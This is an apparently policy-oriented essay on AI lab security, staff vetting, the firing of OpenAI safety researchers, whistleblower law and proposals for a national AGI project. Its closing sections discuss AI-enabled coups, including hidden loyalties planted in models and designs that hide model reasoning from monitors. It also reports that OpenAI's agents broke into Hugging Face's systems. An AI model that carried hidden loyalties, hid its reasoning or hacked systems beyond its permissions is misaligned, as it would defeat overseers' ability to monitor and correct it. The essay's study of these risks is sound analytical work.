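A company at SL2 has little protection against its own employees. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal for a national program, Nevo points out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. And a company that pays for strong security when its competitors don't may fall behind them.

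Spies can bribe or blackmail employees, or get one of their own people hired. For Security Level 5 (SL5), Nevo wants two federal agencies, one of them the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), to develop screening for staff with access to sensitive systems. But background investigations often miss people who turn to spying later, so SL5 can't depend on screening alone. Nevo would also limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, and design those systems so that no employee acting alone can copy or change them. Every three months, government hackers would attack the company using real employees' credentials to see how far a rogue employee could get.

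Under Nevo's proposal, the program would first spend two or three years developing the tools, so that companies could adopt them quickly if a model became important enough. A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, has been drafting a standard to turn the level into detailed requirements. The case for preparing early is strong because secure hardware and buildings take years to develop. However, a company with a system for screening staff could also use it against people who are merely troublesome.

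### Vetting by access

A company can limit this danger by investigating only the people who could do serious damage. Khawam and Schnabel propose in Just Security that the vetting of foreign staff should depend on their level of access, and a company could do the same for all staff.

Suppose 50 of a company's 5,000 employees could copy the model weights or disable safeguards. If a full investigation wrongly rejects one harmless person in 20, investigating everyone would wrongly reject about 250 employees, while investigating only those 50 would wrongly reject two or three.

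Graded vetting spares most staff intrusive questions, but the 50 people it examines most closely may also be the hardest to replace, which would give them the most leverage in a refusal. If investigators mistook outspokenness for unreliability in just a few of these cases, they could remove the people most able to lead a refusal.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, limits what private employers may investigate. Under the state's Fair Chance Act, an employer generally can't ask about criminal convictions until it has made a conditional job offer, and must then weigh any conviction against the duties of the job. State and federal law generally bar private employers from requiring lie-detector tests. California also restricts employers' use of credit reports, except for some jobs that involve trade secrets.

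Another state rule forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so an AI company has less freedom to screen for political belief than Truman's loyalty boards had. It is unclear, however, whether opposing an employer's own technology counts as political activity.

Nevo suggests that stricter screening may need exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The commission requires companies that run nuclear power plants to investigate and psychologically assess anyone who may enter sensitive areas unescorted. A narrow exception for AI staff could let companies check for blackmail or hidden foreign payments, but a broad one could also remove legal protection for political activity.

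### What Memorandum 11 offers

In June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which told the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting," sharing threat intelligence and testing companies' defenses. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* describes this effort as voluntary.

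The memorandum has only one phrase about vetting. It could mean searching a watch list for an applicant's name or something close to a clearance investigation. The memorandum also requires agencies to follow existing law, so it doesn't exempt companies from California's rules.

Two other provisions could affect the leverage of AI staff more. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Like the September court ruling against Anthropic, this requirement gives companies a reason to stop their own engineers from doing so in protest. Officials must also start setting up a "Strategic Reserve" of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems when needed. If its members could maintain a company's models, the company's own staff would be easier to replace.

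### Tighter access at OpenAI

OpenAI has moved toward need-to-know rules on its own. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was restricting sensitive projects to named staff. Employees working on one model had to check that a colleague was also in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office.

Access at OpenAI had previously been much wider. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, in a November 2026 report carried by NDTV, that anyone who could access its code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in a single collection. The collection's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls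 and that the main collection doesn't contain model weights.

Some OpenAI employees had warned for years that foreign governments could access the company's technology. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab." According to Reuters, some staff concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

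Recent cases support the warnings. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In July the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's main code repository. Another firm, Cathedral Systems, said in October that it had gained access to Anthropic's internal discussions. The last two were outside attacks, but an intruder who takes over an employee's account can see whatever that employee can. Restricting what each employee can see therefore limits the damage from both hackers and spies.

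The companies have also recruited people from the agencies that developed these methods. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that AI companies are advertising more counterintelligence jobs, mostly at $200,000 to $500,000 a year. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic has added David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, to its national security advisory council. But Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security chiefs, told Reuters that security teams "don't have a veto" over executives.

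Wide access sped up research and also let people learn what other teams were building and object to it. Unlike the rules Oppenheimer accepted at Los Alamos, project tents also restrict discussion inside the organization, so a researcher may not learn about a dangerous design until the company releases it.

### The hidden recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI's security staff found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him.

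Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His trial will begin on 20 January 2027, and he could receive up to five years in prison (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). The indictment of 27 October does not include charges of trade secret theft or economic espionage (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026).

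Prosecutors allege in court filings that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out where OpenAI's leaders met and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. In November they said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, some of which might contain trade secrets. They also said he had uploaded some of them to an online storage service and was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government (Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026)).

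Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to its government. In their motion for his release, they said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume the investigation was complete. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ruled that Alfozan could leave jail on a $1 million bond, according to CNBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

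OpenAI says its AI helped identify Alfozan. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* also describes conventional evidence, including footage of him near the room. A camera installed after the discovery allegedly shows him checking behind the television. It is hard to tell from the outside how much the AI contributed. OpenAI also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

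A citizenship rule would have kept Alfozan out of the company, but he became a permanent resident in 2020, so export controls and the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter presumably didn't cover him. He had studied at MIT and worked at Meta for five years, which would reassure most recruiters. If the allegations are true, limiting what the internal tool showed about executives' plans might have helped more than checking his background.

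### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, the day after OpenAI found the recording device, it dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals resulted from a separate investigation into a suspected leak about the company's model designs. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

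The researchers wanted to preserve a safety feature of current AI models. Before answering, many models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought," which people can read for signs of deception or other misbehavior. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged companies to preserve this feature. Newer designs could do more reasoning internally and leave fewer written steps to read.

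In August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI authorized him to discuss it and that he then shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and METR, an independent AI evaluator, was investigating the attack. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the inquiry, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyze the records, so Korbak and Greenblatt were also in contact.

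On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused," but the company began looking for a leaker. Security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

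OpenAI said publicly that the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* adds that the company said it had found a "pattern of misconduct" but hasn't published details. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

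All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation." Korbak says managers told him he had used unapproved channels to communicate with a third party, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says managers told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

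No court or regulator appears to have ruled on these accounts. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its safety practices and the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The state's claims are also unproven and don't establish why the company dismissed the three.

### A rule for both spies and safety researchers

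OpenAI has a reasonable case for controlling how staff communicate with outsiders. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and it can't check what an employee sent once the message has disappeared. An employee may also misjudge which details a competitor would find useful. If every researcher could decide alone what to share, a spy could leak secrets and claim to be consulting a safety expert.

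Using disappearing messages is weak evidence that someone is a spy. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, since a hacker who breaks into a phone can't read deleted messages. Suppose 25 people know a secret and one of them leaks it using disappearing messages. If half of the 24 innocent people also use them, 13 people use disappearing messages and 12 of them are innocent. Evidence of what each person sent would be much more useful, but it may no longer exist.

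The same rule can therefore stop an employee from giving a design to a foreign government and penalize one who asks an outside evaluator whether the design is safe. The safety concern may be about a trade secret. For example, a researcher who thinks a new design will hide a model's reasoning may be unable to explain why without describing part of the design.

Balesni's proposal also needed discussion between companies. If only one company gave up designs that hide reasoning, its competitors could still develop them and perhaps overtake it. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models requires a commitment from the whole industry. Researchers would find it hard to build support for an agreement to reject such designs if they couldn't tell their counterparts elsewhere what their own companies were considering.

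Approved channels could solve part of the problem. In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, and told employees to share information with them except in certain categories. One excluded category is "model architectures," which the company considers especially likely to leak. METR could therefore examine many of Anthropic's systems without learning about the kind of design change that worried the researchers at OpenAI. OpenAI has run a similar pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said the company had removed some findings that it could otherwise have shared.

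A company could let a few evaluators examine its designs under a strict confidentiality agreement and tell staff in writing whom they may contact and how. It would probably want a record of the conversations to help trace leaks. But staff might not speak frankly if their managers could read everything they told the evaluators. An independent custodian could keep the record and release it only for a specific leak inquiry, though the company would have to trust the custodian with its secrets.

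Clear rules would also make it easier to tell whether an employee had broken one. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside experts or raise safety concerns. Aschenbrenner, who had called for tighter security, had a similar dispute with OpenAI earlier. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

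### An open letter across companies

Staff could protest more safely when they did not discuss secrets. In July 2026 Wang was among the employees of several AI companies who openly signed "Pacing the Frontier," a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Managers had little ground to object under confidentiality rules, because signing the letter did not require anyone to describe an unreleased model.

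The letter also let objectors at different companies find one another and let anyone see that others shared their concerns. Both are conditions for a collective veto, and secrecy usually weakens them. Szilard's petition, by contrast, could circulate only inside a secret project.

In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI might destroy humanity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI then endorsed the idea of slowing frontier research. The letter may have influenced them, but the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation also put pressure on them, so it is hard to know how much the signatures mattered.

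Signing a letter that asks governments to slow AI development is a smaller sacrifice for an engineer than refusing to work on the next model, since she can keep doing her job. There is no evidence that Wang's signature contributed to her dismissal. But colleagues who know that she signed and later lost her job may not be sure of that, and might hesitate to sign a stronger letter.

### What whistleblower law protects

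California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects these employees when they report that a company has violated the act.

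The protection applies to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague covered by the act who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the company's response.

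Suppose a safety researcher has good reason to think a new model could carry out a deadly cyberattack without human control. If she tells the attorney general, SB 53 protects her, even if she had to describe confidential work. If she sends the same information to METR, it probably doesn't, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of her company. The act may not protect an engineer on the training team at all if safety isn't part of her job. A more general California law protects many other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, but building a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal.

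The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report substantial dangers from AI to federal officials or Congress, and would prevent companies from making staff sign those rights away. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign power steal AI technology. It could therefore have helped the OpenAI employees who complained about wide access, as well as those who feared a dangerous model.

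Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would generally protect an engineer who refuses to build the model she has reported. Her employer would have to show that it dismissed her for the refusal and not the report, which could be difficult if the two came close together. Colleagues who also refused but hadn't reported anything themselves would have an even weaker claim.

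## A government-run AI project and the leverage of its staff

An engineer who resigns from an AI company because she distrusts its plans can usually find work at a competitor. If the government merged the leading laboratories into one secret project, she might have no competitor to join, and she would need a clearance to keep her job. The United States has no such project, but several writers and a congressional commission have called for one.

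### Proposals for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* that June. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. He writes that the laboratories, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He doesn't expect formal nationalization.

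A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. They would have to accept "extreme vetting," "constant monitoring," work in rooms built for handling intelligence, and "reduced freedom to leave." The last phrase could refer to travel or to resigning. Researchers who couldn't leave the site could still stop working, but if they couldn't resign, they might be punished for stopping. Aschenbrenner also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since the Manhattan Project was so secret that even the vice president didn't know about it.

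In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes this recommendation as one of many comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. The recommendation sets a goal for the program but does not specify who would work on it or on what terms.

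In *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI looked more closely at staff. They drew on more than 100 interviews to work out how the government could run a project, whether by nationalizing the laboratories or hiring them under contract. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They see a risk in the large share of researchers who are Chinese nationals, and in American citizens with family or financial ties to mainland China. Vetting for such ties would affect many people whom a citizenship rule would admit.

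Some of their sources were employees who wanted tighter security. One former researcher told them that laboratories were cracking down on technical staff suspected of talking to the government. These employees would probably welcome a government project, at least until they had a complaint about the government.

Later plans differ mostly over ownership. President Trump's November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to science, compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). AI companies have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the program, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), but lending computers doesn't put their researchers under government rules.

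In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for full public ownership, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that is too dangerous to leave with its billionaire owners. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he told angry readers that he opposed any bailout for those owners (Ackerman, 2026). A publicly owned laboratory could give its staff more say than a private one does. But if officials also regard AI as a weapon of mass destruction, they are more likely to run the laboratory like a nuclear weapons plant.

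An international project might need less secrecy. The research organization Forethought has compared projects led by the United Nations, a single government, private companies or a coalition. One option, the "Intelsat model," would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure and is named after an international satellite organization. Staff from several countries working on an international project could appeal to more than one government, though each government might also want to vet them.

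### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," named after his preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and that its members include Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's civilian personnel agency. The Director of National Intelligence issues the adjudicative guidelines for security clearances, so Clayton would be well placed to write vetting rules for a national project if the president wanted one.

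For now, Clayton leads a task force rather than a laboratory. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* account of the charter, says the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Under the charter, companies remain the main managers of risk, and the task force is to recommend improvements under existing legal powers. Officials can extend its work or transfer it to an agency. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that members will consider whether laboratories should have to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The reported topics do not include staff vetting.

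Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Meanwhile, the White House has published dates that six companies agreed to at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance a month later. These steps concern the safety of models, but they could still help staff if auditors talk to them privately.

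Two other new bodies have similar names. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force coordinates investigations and lawsuits and represents the department in dealings with Clayton's group (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent reports that experts want it to publish as much as it did under its old name (*Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

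### The same engineer in a company and in a classified project

Suppose an engineer who trains AI models at a private company moves to a classified government project and does the same work there. The table compares her position in the two jobs.

| | Private AI company | Classified project |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of purpose | Often broad, but narrower where managers restrict sensitive work | What her task requires |
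| Contact with colleagues elsewhere | Free, apart from trade secrets | On project matters, only with cleared people who need the information |
| Speaking after she leaves | Free, apart from trade secrets | Free, apart from classified information, which it can be a crime to reveal |
| Other employers for her skills | Several | Few or none, if the project has absorbed its rivals |
| Who can replace her | Anyone the company can hire | People with a clearance, or people officials admit early |

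Even a company engineer who knows little about a model's purpose will usually learn it when the company releases the model. A secret government project may never release its model, so an engineer there could work on it for years without learning how the government uses it.

Contact between laboratories matters because any one company has few objectors. According to Townhall, more than 1,300 employees of rival companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in 2026. Staff of a classified project could perhaps sign a letter as general as this one, but many would want their security office's permission first, and asking would identify them as likely signers.

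Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, could warn the public as soon as he resigned. A former member of a secret project could also call AI dangerous, but she couldn't give her reasons if they were classified. The public couldn't tell whether she had seen something alarming or simply held a common opinion.

Replacing a staff member might take longer in the classified project because new hires would have to wait for clearances, unless officials used interim access or the planned reserve of outside experts.

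A merger could also help objectors. It would bring people who now work for competitors into one organization, where they could get to know one another. The government could also no longer turn to another supplier, as it did when Anthropic refused its terms in February.

The staff's leverage depends on how many of the available specialists the project employs. Suppose 1,000 people can do the most advanced AI research, outsiders would refuse at the same rate as staff, and an employer can recruit one in five willing outsiders before its deadline. A company that employed 200 of the 1,000 would run short only if at least 89 of them, or more than 44 percent, refused. A national project that employed 800 would run short if 39, or about 5 percent, refused. If the project employed only 300, in line with Aschenbrenner's "few hundred", 96 people, or about 32 percent, would have to refuse.

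A large merged project would therefore be the most vulnerable to a refusal by its staff, if they knew what they were refusing and could organize in secret. Its managers would have good reason to prevent both.

### Why a single project could make a coup easier

As Gene Sharp's theory of power would predict, even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern, and any of these people might refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out this dependence and argues that advanced AI could remove much of it and let a small group, or even one person, seize power.

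Forethought's summary of its report lists three dangers. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Someone could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into AI systems that seem to serve the public. Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Staff refusals matter less when a loyal AI workforce can do the objectors' jobs. Giving a model a hidden loyalty requires help or silence from at least some of the people who train it, and their colleagues might notice. Exclusive access to AI systems is hardest to keep when many employees know what the systems can do and can tell others.

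In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner similarly writes that a company's chief executive might be able to overthrow the government without employees' cooperation, because AI would by then have taken over most of their work. He uses this to argue against leaving AGI to private companies, but it applies equally to the head of a government project.

Merging the laboratories could add to the danger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects, and closer ties to the government. Fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A monopoly could also keep its best systems to itself, whereas competing companies have commercial reasons to sell theirs widely.

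Suppose someone has hidden a loyalty in a model, and each outside group of experts that examines it has a 30 percent chance of finding it. If four groups examine the model independently, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of them will find it. But the groups would need access to the model, and competing companies don't necessarily show one another models they haven't released.

In the fastest scenarios, the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to decide what happens next. It might hand power back to elected leaders or share its models, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that this would be the project's own choice. If AI did most of the project's work by then, its staff might have little influence on that choice.

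### Oaths, inspectors and Congress

Aschenbrenner answers that the government already has the force to seize power and that old institutions restrain it. He names courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, and contrasts them with the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories, which he says collapsed the first time anyone tested them. This is a fair argument against trusting chief executives, but generals are also staff, and AI might make their cooperation unnecessary.

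Federal employees swear to support and defend the Constitution, and a researcher who had taken this oath might be more willing to disobey an illegal order. Contractors' staff don't normally take it, so many researchers in the joint venture Aschenbrenner describes might never have done so. The project could require everyone to take the oath. Even then, need-to-know rules could keep a researcher from learning enough about an order to recognize that it was illegal.

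A staff member could give evidence of misuse to an inspector general without breaking secrecy, and the whistleblower rules for cleared staff would cover her report. But the president can remove an inspector general, so this protection is limited when the president is misusing the project.

Congress is more independent. It can demand testimony and withhold money. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan has also criticized the lack of congressional authorization for the administration's AI strategy, according to Hindustan Times. But Congress works slowly. Aschenbrenner expects a year in which the situation changes every week. At that pace, a committee that took three months to get documents could be investigating a system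 the project had already replaced.

Harris and Harris want controls similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. The American nuclear system is a poor model for this. As War on the Rocks points out, it gives the president sole authority to order a launch, while some other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person. Copying the American system would protect an AI project much better against a rogue engineer than against a rogue president.

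The best practical argument for a single project is protection from theft. A foreign spy who steals a model could use it without answering to any American institution. One project would have fewer separate security systems to defend and could draw on the intelligence agencies. Forethought accepts this but thinks the project would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and that the government could help protect several companies instead. Common Dreams reports that Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have warned that a country openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage its efforts.

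The two sides disagree partly because they compare a national project with different alternatives. Aschenbrenner compares it with poorly guarded start-ups under powerful chief executives, while Forethought compares it with several companies under competent regulation. Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain. It asks what would stop a project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power." A large human staff would be one safeguard for as long as the project needed those people.

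### How automated research changes the leverage of staff

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic measured this itself, used its own models to make the ratings, and counted work that people still supervised, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude could replace 26 percent of the researchers. Laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that AI wrote as much as half of their laboratory's code, but a manager may still need the engineer who decides what code to write and whether it works.

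Suppose, however, that AI could take over a share *s* of the posts on a project when people refuse to work. As before, *N* people can do the research, *M* of them are on the project, a share *a* refuses, and the employer can recruit a fraction *q* of willing outsiders in time. The project then runs short only when

*aM* > *sM* + *q*(*N* − *M*)(1 − *a*).

With *N* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.2, as in the earlier example, the share that must refuse rises as follows.

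| Share of posts AI could take over | Company with 200 staff | Project with 300 staff | Project with 800 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| 26% | 59% | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 72% | 66% | 52% |
| 90% | 94% | 93% | 90% |

Automation affects the staff's leverage most in the largest project. Without it, 39 of 800 people could leave a gap by refusing to work, but if AI could take over 26 percent of the posts, 237 people would have to refuse. If AI could take over 90 percent, merging the laboratories would hardly change the staff's leverage, because nearly everyone would have to refuse in any of the three organizations.

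These figures assume that the project keeps all its staff. If it dismissed everyone whose work AI could do, each remaining person might matter more. Suppose 20 people supervise the AI researchers, the models can't do these jobs, and no outsider understands the system well enough to take over. If one of the 20 refused, the project couldn't replace that person.

A staff of 20 is also much easier to vet than a staff of 500. Suppose one in ten of 500 candidates would refuse an improper order, and the project has a test that flags 80 percent of these people but also 16 percent of the rest. The test would flag 112 candidates and pass 388, of whom only ten would refuse. A project that needed all 500 could hardly reject 112 of them, but one that needed 20 could choose from the 388 who passed. For a team of 20 picked at random, the test would raise the chance of having no objectors from about 12 percent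 to about 59 percent.

Such a test remains hypothetical, and a project with so few posts might not need one. Managers could spend months on each candidate, or appoint people whose opinions they had known for years. They would have a strong security reason to be this careful, since one spy among the 20 could do enormous damage, but their selection could also leave the project without anyone likely to object.

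Selection can still fail when people change their minds. Someone who supervises AI researchers would probably learn more about the project's purpose than a programmer on a large team. With only 19 colleagues, she could also speak to each of them. She might persuade several of them, or the first one she approached might report her.

### Whether the proposed safeguards restore a veto

Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to prevent a seizure of power, and some would weaken a staff veto. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company could control them all through hidden loyalties. But with several providers, the staff of one company can't stop the government by refusing, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. A person who worries more about coups than particular weapons might reasonably accept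 a weaker staff veto.

Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the initial training and safety testing of models. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Other employers would stay in business, so an engineer who resigned could still find related work. Outside experts would still be able to judge what the project was doing, but they could also replace the engineer. Refusing would therefore do less harm both to her and to the project.

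Senate confirmation could keep an obviously unsuitable person from running the project. Senators could also ask a nominee under oath how the project would treat people who refused to work, though confirmation would give staff no power after the vote.

Davidson and colleagues also propose audits of AI models for secret loyalties. These need only a few experts, so they remain possible in a heavily automated project. An auditor who finds a hidden loyalty can report it, but she can stop the model's use only if the rules require her approval and the project's leaders can't dismiss her. She could then veto its use without needing colleagues to join her.

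The proposed rules against AI misuse might do more. If engineers trained a model to refuse to help anyone seize power, it could keep refusing after it had replaced most of them. The engineers would have used their leverage while the project still needed them. Officials have reasons to resist this, since a model that refuses improper orders may also refuse proper ones, and Claude's refusals have already counted against Anthropic in court.

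The project's leaders could also retrain the models to remove the refusals. To prevent that, any change to the refusals could require approval from several people whom the leaders can't replace. This safeguard would fail if the leaders could get the models to do the retraining without those people.
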